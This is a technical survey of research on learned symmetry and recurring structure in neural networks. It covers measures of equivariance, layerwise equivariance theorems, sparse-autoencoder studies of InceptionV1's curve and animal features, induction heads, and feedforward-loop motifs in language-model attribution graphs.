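Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how fast a network departs from perfect equivariance when the input starts to move. Let T_t rotate an image by a small angle t, and let T′_t be the matching operation on the output. If the network f is equivariant, one can rotate the image, run the network, undo the rotation on the output and always get f(x) back. The Lie derivative is the rate at which this result changes at t = 0:

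L f(x) = d/dt [ T′_t⁻¹ f(T_t x) ] at t = 0

A classifier's answer should stay the same, so T′ does nothing. The researchers square the length of the derivative, divide by the number of outputs and average over many images. They call the result the local equivariance error (LEE).

For example, rotating a point (x, y) around the origin does not change x² + y², so the Lie derivative of that function is zero everywhere. For x² + 2y², the derivative is 2xy. At (1, 1), the function's output changes at a rate of 2 per radian, but at (1, 0) the rate is zero even though the function is not invariant. The measure therefore needs an average over many inputs.

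The Lie derivative also obeys a chain rule, which divides the error among the layers:

L f = Σᵢ Jᵢ · L fᵢ

L fᵢ is the error that layer i introduces, and Jᵢ describes how much the later layers magnify or shrink it. The contributions can partly cancel, so their sizes need not add up to the total.

In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and from nonlinear steps such as ReLU. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to aliasing, which happens when a grid is too coarse for the detail it has to represent. Downsampling makes the grid coarser, and ReLU creates sharp corners with finer detail than its input had. For example, six stripes sampled at eight points look exactly like two stripes, and if the six move slightly to the right, the two appear to move three times as far to the left. In ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for shifts, rotations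 and changes of scale, which supports a common cause.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to 410 trained image classifiers. These included vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, and Mixers, which process patches with perceptrons instead of attention. More accurate models generally had a lower translation error. Among models of similar accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than the others, although convolution is designed to handle shifts. The trends were similar for rotation and shearing.

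Training mattered more than design in several comparisons. Blurring a ResNet-50's activations before downsampling to prevent aliasing reduced its equivariance error, but larger models, more data or better training methods produced bigger reductions elsewhere. One of the better training methods relied on blending training images together, which has no obvious connection to equivariance. The link between equivariance and accuracy is only a correlation, and a good classifier may just be more stable under all sorts of small changes.

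Learned symmetry was also weaker on test images than on training images, and weaker still on medical images, for both convolutional networks and transformers. But with enough training, a transformer can compete with networks built for symmetry. A pretrained vision transformer, fine-tuned on randomly rotated digits, misclassified 1.14% of the test images, half the error rate of Cohen and Welling's network. The best equivariant design in the comparison had an error rate of 0.68%.

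### Matching one channel to another

LEE does not show whether a feature has a rotated partner. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* comes closer to automating the search for families. For each channel c, the researchers rotated the image and looked for the channel c′ in the same layer that best predicted the result:

equivariance of c = max over c′ of corr( c on the rotated image, rotated map of c′ on the original image )

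The invariance score compares c only with itself. A pair of mirrored detectors therefore scores high on equivariance to mirroring and low on invariance. Some good matches will occur by chance, especially in layers with many channels.

The researchers trained small convolutional networks on three versions of a digit dataset: upright digits, rotated digits labelled by digit alone, and rotated digits labelled by digit and angle. In the early and middle layers of all three, rotation equivariance was much higher than rotation invariance, so the networks had learned rotated copies of features in different channels more than symmetrical filters. These scores were about the same for all three versions until the late layers, so the early copies did not depend on the task involving rotation.

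Other experiments compared the effects of training and design on translation equivariance:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Random crops, or a varied mix of image edits | Higher from the middle layers onwards |
| Horizontal flips | No clear effect |
| Pasting part of one training image into another | Lower in the middle layers |
| More channels in every layer | Lower in the hidden layers, about the same at the end |
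| Convolution instead of a vision transformer or Mixer | Higher in the early and middle layers |

The researchers suggest that narrow networks learn more equivariance because they have to represent images more compactly. They also compared the equivariance scores of six ImageNet models with their accuracy, though six models are too few to settle how the two are related. Translation equivariance in the early and middle layers rose somewhat with accuracy, and ranking the models by translation equivariance in the final layer gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Rotation equivariance before pooling had little relation to accuracy.

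Gruver and colleagues and the group that reported better scores for convolution measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Gruver and colleagues compared models mainly by their outputs and used infinitesimal movements. The other group compared hidden layers and used whole-pixel shifts, which hide aliasing. A transformer can produce stable outputs even if its hidden layers are less regular. In the rotation tests, the vision transformer scored below the convolutional networks in the hidden layers but above them after pooling.

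### Measures with fewer assumptions

Researchers must decide how a hidden layer should transform before they can calculate its LEE. Gruver and colleagues' method rotates each channel's grid but does not swap channels, so it would count activity passing between curve detectors as an error.

*Measuring Learned Equivariance* avoids this by comparing relationships between images. If two images produce similar activations, their rotated versions should also produce similar activations, whichever channels carry them. The paper measures this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when the pattern of similarities is identical before and after rotation. A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance if the hidden transformation preserves distances, but a score of 1 does not prove equivariance.

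The researchers compared the two measures on networks that process sets of points. Lower numbers should mean more equivariance:

| Network | LEE | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Built to be exactly equivariant | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Ordinary, trained with rotated copies | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Ordinary, trained without them | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

LEE ranked the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first, partly because an untrained network hardly responds to its input. This problem makes the division of rotation error among hidden layers less reliable, but it does not undermine the comparison of 410 classifiers, because the correct behaviour of a classifier's output is known.

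Training with transformed images increased CKA in the final layer for most tasks. Colouring greyscale photographs was an exception, possibly because it depends more on texture than on position.

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, scored equivariance and invariance separately in a ResNet-18, using small shifts, rotations and changes of size. Equivariance started at about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the data. Training on transformed images raised both equivariance, from about 0.45 to 0.62 in the deeper layers, and invariance, from about 0.28 to 0.41 in the deepest layer. Their measure misses symmetries that mix channels, so it may understate the equivariance of the later layers.

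### Must the layers be symmetric too?

In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023), Bökman and Kahl asked whether an equivariant network must consist of equivariant layers. A network can be equivariant without them. Suppose a network has two inputs and one hidden neuron, which is connected only to the first input and has an output weight of zero. The network always outputs zero, so swapping the inputs doesn't change the output. The swap does change the hidden neuron's activation, however, and no operation on that one neuron can compensate for the change. Setting the neuron's input weights to zero as well would make the layers equivariant.

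Bökman and Kahl's other example is closer to real data. If every image contains a shape and its mirrored copy, a network can detect the shape facing only one way and still give the same answer when the image is mirrored. The network is then invariant on those images without a mirrored detector, but it is not invariant on images in general.

They also used a property of ReLU to work out what a hidden symmetry can look like. One can move an invertible matrix from one side of ReLU to the other only if the matrix reorders the neurons and multiplies them by positive numbers. A symmetry of this kind has to exchange whole neurons, which helps explain why researchers find families of neurons and not only symmetric mixtures. For mirroring in a convolutional layer, the condition on the weights is

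flip(W) = P_out W P_in

where flip mirrors every grid of weights, and P_in and P_out swap channels. This is the relation that Olah and colleagues had observed between mirrored features.

Bökman and Kahl conjectured that most convolutional networks come close to satisfying this condition if mirrored images are as common in training as the originals. A second training run that starts from mirrored filters and uses mirrored images in the same order would produce an exact mirror image of the first network, and this run is just as likely to occur. Entezari and colleagues had earlier conjectured that one can usually reorder the channels of two trained networks so that the average of their weights still works well. If that holds for a network and its mirror image, each filter must be roughly symmetric or have a mirrored partner.

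To test this, they aligned 11-layer networks with their own mirror images, averaged the weights and recorded the relative loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Networks averaged | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained without mirrored images, with its mirror image | 5.0% |
| Trained with mirrored images, with its mirror image | 4.0% |
| Also penalized for treating mirrored images differently, with its mirror image | 0.2% |
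| Two separately trained networks | 5.1% |

The penalized networks support the conjecture well. The evidence from ordinary training is weaker, because those networks were only slightly closer to their own mirror images than to unrelated networks. The result was clearer for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where averaging the network with its mirror image lowered accuracy by about 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 20 points in earlier work that averaged two separate networks.

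### Identifiability

The theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues depends on how far a network's function determines its weights. It never determines them completely, because reordering the neurons in a layer, and the next layer's weights to match, leaves the function unchanged. With tanh, so does reversing the sign of all the weights into and out of a neuron. Such changes only relabel the hidden neurons. A set of weights is identifiable if every other set that computes the same function differs from it by exactly one relabelling.

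Unused neurons prevent this. Shahverdi and colleagues give the example of a network with two hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = −2σ(x₁ + x₂) + 0·σ(2x₁ + 3x₂)

Here σ is the nonlinear step. Swapping the inputs changes the second neuron's value but not the output. The output does not depend on that neuron, so its input weights could have any values without changing the function. Setting them to zero makes the first layer symmetric.

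The theorem therefore allows "weakly identifiable" weights, which come from a smaller network with identifiable weights, with any extra neurons either completely switched off or copies of others. Mathematicians have proved the required property for tanh, a broad family of S-shaped functions, sufficiently high powers, and linear networks with hidden layers of equal width. Shahverdi and colleagues conjecture that it holds much more widely if one may first replace the weights with others that compute the same function.

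### The layerwise equivariance theorem

Write the network as a chain of layers, f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f₁, and let G be a group of transformations that act on its inputs and outputs. Suppose that f(gx) = g f(x) for every g in G and every input x, and that the weights are weakly identifiable. Then G also acts on every hidden layer, through operations ρᵢ(g), so that

fᵢ( ρᵢ₋₁(g) z ) = ρᵢ(g) fᵢ(z)

for every layer i and every z that could enter it. At the two ends, ρ₀(g) and ρ_L(g) are the given transformations of the input and output. In other words, every layer is equivariant.

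The proof is short. For a multilayer perceptron with identifiable weights, it has four steps:

1. Choose a transformation g. Replace the first layer's weight matrix W₁ with W₁g, and apply g⁻¹ to the last layer's weights and biases. Leave the other layers alone.
2. The altered network computes g⁻¹f(gx). Because f is equivariant, this equals f(x), so the function has not changed.
3. By identifiability, exactly one relabelling k₁, …, k_{L−1} of the hidden layers turns the old weights into the new ones. The middle layers still have their old weights, so relabelling the input of such a layer must have the same effect as relabelling its output: fᵢ(kᵢ₋₁z) = kᵢfᵢ(z). In the first layer, the same reasoning gives f₁(gx) = k₁f₁(x).
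4. Repeat this for every g. Since each relabelling is unique, the relabellings for two successive transformations must combine into the one for their product. They therefore form an action of G.

An invented tanh network shows the argument at work:

f(x₁, x₂) = tanh(2x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ + 2x₂)

Swapping the inputs leaves the output unchanged. Swapping the columns of the first weight matrix instead makes each neuron compute what the other did before. Only swapping the two neurons' labels accounts for this. The neurons are a pair of transformed copies, like InceptionV1's left-facing and right-facing snout detectors.

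### Mirrored filters and swapping heads

Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated the theorem with four-layer perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10, some to reconstruct the images and others to classify them. In the second half of training, they added a penalty for breaking left-right symmetry. They then sorted the 64 filters in each network's first layer by eye.

When the first layer used tanh, the networks encoded the symmetry with symmetric filters and with pairs in which one filter was the mirror image of the other. In some pairs the mirrored copy also had the opposite sign, as one would expect with tanh. The networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, had many filters whose partner was a negated copy without any mirroring, especially when the task was reconstruction. Both GELU and ReLU satisfy

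σ(x) − σ(−x) = x

so a neuron and its negated copy can pass a value through the layer unchanged. This is useful for reconstructing an image, and it lets a network be equivariant without exchanging neurons.

In another network, researchers replaced the first layer with an attention layer that had eight heads. When they mirrored an image, most heads' attention patterns were roughly mirrored too, but the first and fifth heads also swapped patterns. Whole heads can apparently form mirrored pairs, as neurons do.

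These experiments are illustrations more than tests, because the researchers chose the training settings partly to make the filters easy to recognize and reported few numbers. Even the tanh networks used GELU in their later layers, so the identifiability proofs do not strictly cover them.

### ReLU, skip connections and approximate symmetry

The same bypass makes ReLU difficult for the theorem. Four ReLU neurons that compute x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂ before the nonlinear step can pass on both inputs exactly. So can four neurons that compute x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and their negatives, and no reordering or rescaling turns one set into the other. A network that returns its two inputs unchanged is equivariant to a 30-degree rotation, but no reordering of its four neurons matches that rotation.

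Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, showed that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a whole region of weights that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. They also found regions where the weights are not identifiable even though the network has no removable neurons. The theorem can apply to equivariant networks in the first kind of region. However, equivariant weights are special, and nobody has shown that training usually leads to that kind of region.

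The theorem also does not cover networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are standard in residual networks and transformers. Experiments suggest that symmetry can still take an orderly form in such networks. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with skip connections on three-dimensional point clouds. The attention score between points xᵢ and xⱼ is proportional to xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, the score depends only on the points' lengths and the angle between them, so rotation does not change it. After training with 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention patterns for new objects barely changed under rotation. The transformers needed more copies to learn combinations of shifts, rotations and changes of size, and transformations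 that distort angles were the hardest to learn.

Exact equivariance is another demanding assumption. The theorem doesn't estimate how symmetric the layers must be if the whole network is only roughly symmetric. Lenc and Vedaldi's tests of AlexNet showed that ordinary classifiers are not even roughly invariant to large rotations, so the theorem does not explain InceptionV1's ten curve detectors. The experiments with digits also suggest that rotated features in early layers can form without a task that requires them. Mirrored pairs fit the theorem better, because a photograph and its mirror image usually have the same label.

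The theorem also does not predict which hidden symmetry a network will learn, because a layer of symmetric filters and a layer of mirrored filter pairs both satisfy it.

### Fourier features

A related theorem describes the features more specifically but covers a narrower class of networks. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proved that if certain networks are invariant to a finite group, their weights must be that group's harmonics, up to a linear transformation. For shifts around a ring, the harmonics are ordinary waves.

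The argument is easiest to follow for a single neuron with complex weights w₁ to w_d, which reads d inputs arranged in a ring and outputs |Σ wⱼxⱼ|². If the output is invariant to shifting the inputs, it is also invariant to shifting the weights. Two lists of weights give the same output for every input only if one list is the other multiplied by a complex number c of size 1. Each weight is therefore c times its neighbour. Going once around the ring returns to the starting weight, so cᵈ = 1 and

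wⱼ = w₀ · e^(2πijk/d)

for some whole number k. The weights form a wave with k full cycles around the ring.

Marchetti and colleagues extended this to groups in which the order of transformations matters, where the harmonics are matrices. They also showed that one can recover the group's full multiplication table from the weights, even if the network is only approximately invariant, within certain bounds. They present the theory as an explanation for the wave-like features common in brains and artificial networks. It only partly explains the Gabor filters in image classifiers, because the waves in the theorem have constant strength, while a Gabor filter fades towards its border.

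## Structure among features in vision models, 2024 to 2025

Bökman and Kahl's condition for hidden symmetry involves exchanging whole neurons, and researchers in 2020 and 2021 also counted neurons to identify families and specialized branches. Superposition makes such counts unreliable. If a feature is spread over several neurons, none of them has to look like a detector for it, and a researcher who examines the layer one neuron at a time will miss it. A feature can also extend over several branches, so researchers may misjudge where it is if they rely on its most recognizable neuron. Weight banding is less affected because the stripes are visible whatever the channels detect.

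From 2024, Liv Gorton and Matthew Bozoukov searched InceptionV1 again, using features instead of neurons as the unit.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small model that researchers train on another network's activations. It turns each list of activations into a longer list of feature activations, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list from the few that remain. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe the standard form. With ReLU and the most common penalty, it is

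f = ReLU( W_e x + b_e )
x̂ = W_d f + b_d
loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the list of activations at one image position, f is the list of feature activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, which shows how strongly each neuron contributes to that feature. The loss adds the reconstruction error to the total feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Making f smaller and W_d larger could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers either fix the length of each direction or include it in the penalty.

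In an invented example, three neurons respond to a left-hand curve with (3, 4, 0) and to a right-hand curve with (3, 0, 4). The first neuron responds equally to both, so it looks like a double curve detector. A dictionary with one direction per neuron can rebuild either response exactly, with a total activity of 3 + 4 = 7. A dictionary with the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) can rebuild either response with one active feature at a strength of 5. The penalty on total activity therefore favours the second dictionary, whose features are the two curves.

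### The missing curve detectors

For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers. In mixed3b, which contains the ten known curve detectors, the autoencoder covered only the 96 neurons of the 5×5 branch and had eight times as many features as neurons. It trained on about five billion activations. Most image positions show background and produce little activity, so Gorton sampled strongly active positions more often.

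Gorton then tested the features on artificial curves, as in *Curve Detectors*. Some features closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to curves at angles between those the neurons detected. The layer therefore does represent curves at those angles, but through combinations of neurons rather than individual ones. This brings the family closer to the ideal equation for rotation, which assumes evenly spaced detectors. How close is unclear, because Gorton plotted only some of the new detectors and did not measure their spacing.

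Gorton also examined neuron 359, one of the double curve neurons that partly fill the gaps. It splits mainly into two single curve features and one double curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was an error of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. The double curve feature's maximum activation fell and those of the single curve features rose, as expected if the neuron takes part in two separate features.

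The autoencoder also split other neurons. It broke down neuron 44 in the second convolutional layer, which researchers had been unable to classify, into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters. It split a mixed3b neuron that detects boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector at the same angle. These findings come from an early report based on examples, which Gorton thought were representative but did not try to show systematically.

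### How many curve detectors there are

The new detectors do not give the family a definite size, because the number of features depends partly on the autoencoder. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points around a circle, a simple stand-in for a curve's orientation. Suppose the dictionary has N evenly spaced directions of length 1. A point that lies on one of them needs a total activity of 1. A point midway between two neighbours needs both, and the total is

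1 / cos(180° / N)

This is 1.41 for four directions, 1.08 for eight and 1.01 for 24. Each added direction lowers the loss, so a larger autoencoder may divide the same circle into finer pieces. In the experiments, the loss could keep falling until dozens of features represented the circle. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as activations of varying strength would, the loss stopped falling after far fewer features. Michaud and colleagues do not know which case is closer to real networks.

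Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways an autoencoder can represent a continuous family. It can tile the family with narrow detectors, or use a few directions that together span it. They found that real autoencoders mix the two, which makes the family hard to recognize from any single feature. In synthetic data, they could still recover the families by looking at which features tended to fire together and which tended to exclude each other.

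Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, went further and changed the unit again. Their model switches whole blocks of directions on or off together. On InceptionV1, one block of 16 directions responded to curves at every angle. As an artificial curve turned through a full circle, the block's output m traced a closed loop, which they split into waves:

m(θ) = Σ ( p_ω cos ωθ + q_ω sin ωθ ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, …

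The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. Turning the curve by 10 degrees advances the first wave by 10 degrees, the second by 20 and the third by 30. A fixed linear map therefore predicts the effect of rotation, as in Lenc and Vedaldi's definition of equivariance, with no need to match one neuron with another.

Fel and colleagues regard the curve neurons and the autoencoder features as fragmented views of this one object. To check whether noise could explain the higher waves, they fed the block a pure first wave with added noise. This put only 0.04% of the variation into each higher wave, which rules out noise. But a ring of detectors with narrow, bell-shaped responses would also produce higher waves, because a narrow bump cannot be built from the first wave alone. The result is therefore compatible with either a set of separate detectors or a single continuous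 feature.

### Group crosscoders

Neurons and ordinary autoencoder features are not labelled by family. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated the search for families. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several sets of activations, such as those of different layers. Gorton's version learns one dictionary for the activations from transformed copies of the same image.

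Let a(gI) be the layer's activations when transformation g has been applied to image I. The encoder receives only the activations for the original image, and the decoder has to predict those for every copy:

f = ReLU( W_e a(I) + b_e )
[ â(gI) for every g ] = W_d f + b_d
loss = Σ_g |a(gI) − â(gI)|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ |dᵢ|

Column dᵢ of W_d belongs to feature i. It has one block per transformation, and each block describes the layer's response to the feature after that transformation.

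Gorton used 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, and their 16 mirrored versions, which together form the dihedral group of order 32. Each feature in the layer, mixed3b, therefore has 32 blocks of 480 numbers. The program tracked the same point in the image through every transformation and left out points near the border.

A simplified case with four rotations shows how the blocks reveal a family. Let c₁ to c₄ be the layer's responses to a curve at four angles, and let h and v be its responses to a horizontal and a vertical line.

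| Feature | Original | Turned 90° | Turned 180° | Turned 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve at 0° | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ |
| Curve at 90° | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | c₁ |
| Horizontal line | h | v | h | v |

If the four curve responses have nothing in common, the two curve features look unrelated when compared block by block. Moving one feature's blocks along by one place makes them identical. Gorton therefore scored each pair by its best match over all such rearrangements:

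similarity(i, j) = max over g of cos( dᵢ, g·dⱼ )

The blocks within one feature also show its symmetry. The line's first and third blocks are the same, so the feature repeats after half a turn.

On a two-dimensional map of these similarities, the features formed clusters that largely matched families Olah's group had described by hand. One cluster contained corners and divots, ordered roughly from angular to curved. A curve feature had to be rotated a full turn to match itself, and a line feature half a turn, as the 2020 account would predict.

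The families were harder to separate on a similar map of ordinary autoencoder features. Gorton made that map with plain similarity, without the search over rearrangements, so the clearer separation may come from the measure as much as from the crosscoder. Taking the best of 32 matches also raises the scores of unrelated features. The paper does not compare the results with an untrained network or count how many of the earlier families the method recovered. It also covers only rotation and reflection, which leaves out families that differ in hue or scale.

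A crosscoder's dictionary grows in proportion to the number of transformations. In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) instead learn each feature once, along with a matrix that converts an image's activations into those for its rotated copy. On images of simple shapes, such matrices predicted more than 97% of the variation in the rotated copies' activations in three networks. In one, a vision transformer, the unrotated activations alone predicted 95%, so the matrix improved the prediction only slightly.

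Erdogan and Lucic also warn that symmetric data make it harder to identify a unique dictionary. Classifiers of shapes, galaxies and blood cells were more accurate when they used Erdogan and Lucic's features than when they used features from ordinary autoencoders or group crosscoders, but Erdogan and Lucic's features often reconstructed the activations less well. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

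### Features that cross branches

Gorton first trained on single branches to save computation, assuming that a feature would usually sit in the branch with the most suitable window. Later experiments on all of mixed3b contradicted this assumption. No feature lay entirely in the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated features had about 80% of their positive weight there, while others had almost none. Gorton calls this spread of features across branches cross-branch superposition.

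Curve detectors were disproportionately common among the most concentrated features, as the 2021 neuron count would suggest, but curves are less self-contained than that count implied. In preliminary tests of later layers, mixed4e looked similar to mixed3b, but only a small fraction of mixed5b features were strongly concentrated in the 5×5 branch.

### Animals and colour in mixed4a to mixed4e

Bozoukov trained whole-layer autoencoders on the five modules from mixed4a to mixed4e. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as its layer had channels. They enforced sparsity with TopK, which keeps the 32 most active features at each position and sets the rest to zero, rather than with a penalty. Bozoukov trained each one on about a billion activations, taken from the ten most active positions in each image.

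| Module | Branch | Features that Bozoukov reports there |
|---|---|---|
| mixed4a | 5×5 | Complex geometric shapes |
| mixed4b | 5×5 | Animals in particular poses or positions |
| mixed4c | 5×5 | A mixture of poses and general animal features |
| mixed4d | 5×5 | Animal parts and particular species |
| mixed4d | 1×1 | Colour |
| mixed4e | 5×5 | Particular species |

Colour had been in the 5×5 branch in mixed3a, so a kind of feature does not always stay with one window size.

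For many animal-part features in mixed4d, the share in the 5×5 branch is between 0.4 and 0.6. Bozoukov also describes a mixed4c feature as specialized, with about 40% of its norm, or length, in that branch. Bozoukov doesn't report what share an evenly spread feature would have, so these numbers alone don't show whether the features are localized.

The baseline depends on how one calculates the share. In the invented example, suppose that only the first neuron belongs to the branch. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) then has 36% of its squared weight there, but the part inside the branch is 60% as long as the whole direction. For a feature spread evenly over a layer, the two methods give these values:

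| Module | Channels in the 5×5 branch | Reported share | Even spread, by squared weight | Even spread, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | 96 of 480 | Up to about 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| mixed4c | 64 of 512 | About 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| mixed4d | 64 of 528 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The animal features are three to five times as concentrated as an even spread when measured by squared weight, but those at the lower end are barely above an even spread when measured by length. The curve features of mixed3b are well above an even spread by both measures. A branch whose channels are generally more active could also score higher for every feature, so the best comparison would be with the layer's average feature.

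Even on the generous reading, about half of a typical animal-part feature lies in branches other than the 5×5, so "concentrated" is a more accurate word than "localized". Silencing the 5×5 branch and checking whether the rest of the layer still carries the feature would test how much the location matters, but Bozoukov did not report doing this.

Bozoukov also argues that the 5×5 branch of one module builds on the features of the 5×5 branch in the module before it. In one circuit, mixed4b features for animals facing left and right feed a mixed4c feature for animal faces, which feeds mixed4d features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. Each draws more on the 5×5 branch than on any other. This would be a new kind of specialization, because the branches rejoin after every module and the design does not favour links between branches of the same size. The other evidence, that the animal features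 of mixed4b and mixed4c form similar rings on two-dimensional maps, is weaker. But the 5×5 branches of mixed3a and mixed3b, which are also successive modules, specialize in different things.

Bozoukov chose examples to show a trend and did not classify all the features in any branch, so the 2021 comparison with chance cannot be repeated for these layers.

The evidence for families holds up better than the evidence for branch specialization when features are studied instead of neurons. The curve family gained members at angles where it had seemed incomplete, and the left-facing and right-facing animals of mixed4b suggest that mirrored pairs also exist among features. Branch specialization is well supported for curves, though it is partial, and the evidence for it in later layers still lacks a baseline for comparison.

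## Recurring structure in language models, 2021 to 2025

Researchers had to look for other kinds of large pattern in language models because text cannot be rotated like an image and transformers have no spatial grids of weights that could form bands. The best established of these patterns is a type of attention head that forms in transformers of every size with at least two layers. Researchers have also proposed that the layers divide into stages, and have found that features active in the same documents tend to point in similar directions.

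### Induction heads

An attention head scores the tokens so far and copies information mainly from those with the highest scores. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found that two heads in different layers can work together to continue a repeated sequence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied such heads in 34 transformers throughout training.

Suppose a model has to predict the token that follows A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token.

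| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Copied from the previous position | – | A | B | C | A |

The first head, a previous-token head, copies each token into the stream of the next token, which produces the bottom row. The second, the induction head, compares the current token, B, with the copies in that row. It finds a match at position 3, so it copies the token at that position, C, and makes C a more likely prediction.

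The rule works for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model cannot have memorized. A head in an ordinary transformer cannot follow the rule alone, because its attention score depends only on the current token and the token it attends to, and induction also requires the token before the attended one. One-layer models therefore never developed induction heads.

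In deeper models, the heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, roughly the first 1 to 2% of training for a large model. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, an ability known as in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability by the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. In both small and large models, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. At a difference of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

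Some predictions became worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model got better at predicting the repeated phrase "The Dursleys". But it got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, which is the kind of mistake an induction head would make.

The heads and the ability could still have had a common cause, so the researchers changed the architecture. A key is the vector that a head uses to score a token. In the modified models, each key is a learned mixture of the token's own key and the previous token's:

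k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁, with s between 0 and 1

This change does the previous-token head's job, so one layer is enough for induction. With it, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. The researchers removed individual heads from small trained models and found that induction heads provided almost all the in-context learning in those without MLP layers. They did not run these ablations on their largest models. For those models, they rated their evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning as medium and correlational.

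*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the finished model depends on it, not that the ability developed because the head formed. The modified architecture is better evidence for the causal claim.

### Later evidence on induction heads

Olsson and colleagues trained most of their models on the same tokens in the same order, which might have determined when induction heads formed. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained a Pythia model with 14 million weights on its original dataset, but in a different order and on different hardware, and induction heads formed again. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that they formed around training step 1,000 of 143,000 in seven Pythia models.

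Induction is more stable than the individual heads that perform it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about one billion weights each and found that induction appeared early in all of them, but the heads responsible changed later in training. In one model, the selectivity score of the strongest early induction head fell from 165 to 3.

The larger claim, that these heads provide most in-context learning in large models, is harder to support. In the seven Pythia models, accuracy on tasks taught by a few examples began to rise when induction heads formed, but kept rising after their scores levelled off. Function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task the examples demonstrate, appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened until the end of training. Induction heads can also do more than copy. Olsson and colleagues found one that matched words across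 English, French and German, and another that put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the right template. These two examples do not show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

An induction head and its partner form a circuit motif, a small wiring pattern that recurs in different models. Architecture determines whether the motif can form, and models probably learn it because names and phrases often repeat in the training text. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a way to suppress induction throughout training by leaving part of the text out of the loss, which suggests that the heads also depend on what the model is trained to predict.

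The induction head is a simple motif. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) used 19 numbers to describe the training of a minimal two-layer transformer. Only three of them grew large, and together they made up an induction head. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the head formed slightly sooner. When and why the heads form in training on natural text is less well understood, and *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) treats both questions as open.

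### Feedforward loops in attribution graphs

Researchers have also looked for motifs among features. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic replaced a language model's MLP layers with a transcoder, a component trained to approximate those layers using sparse features. They then drew attribution graphs, each showing how features influence one another as the model responds to a single prompt. In some graphs, they noticed that one feature often affects another both directly and through a third, a pattern biologists call a feedforward loop.

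One such loop appears in a graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A feature in layer 14 for saying the name of a capital excites a related feature in layer 15, which excites another in layer 16. The layer 14 feature also directly inhibits the one in layer 16. The generic answer "a capital" therefore partly suppresses itself, which favours "Austin".

In the post *applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution 1*, Michael J. Kenney counted three-feature patterns in 99 attribution graphs and compared the counts with those in randomly rewired versions of the same graphs. Feedforward loops were more common in all 99 graphs than in their rewired versions, by an average of 25.7 standard deviations. Olah and colleagues had made no such comparison for their motifs in InceptionV1.

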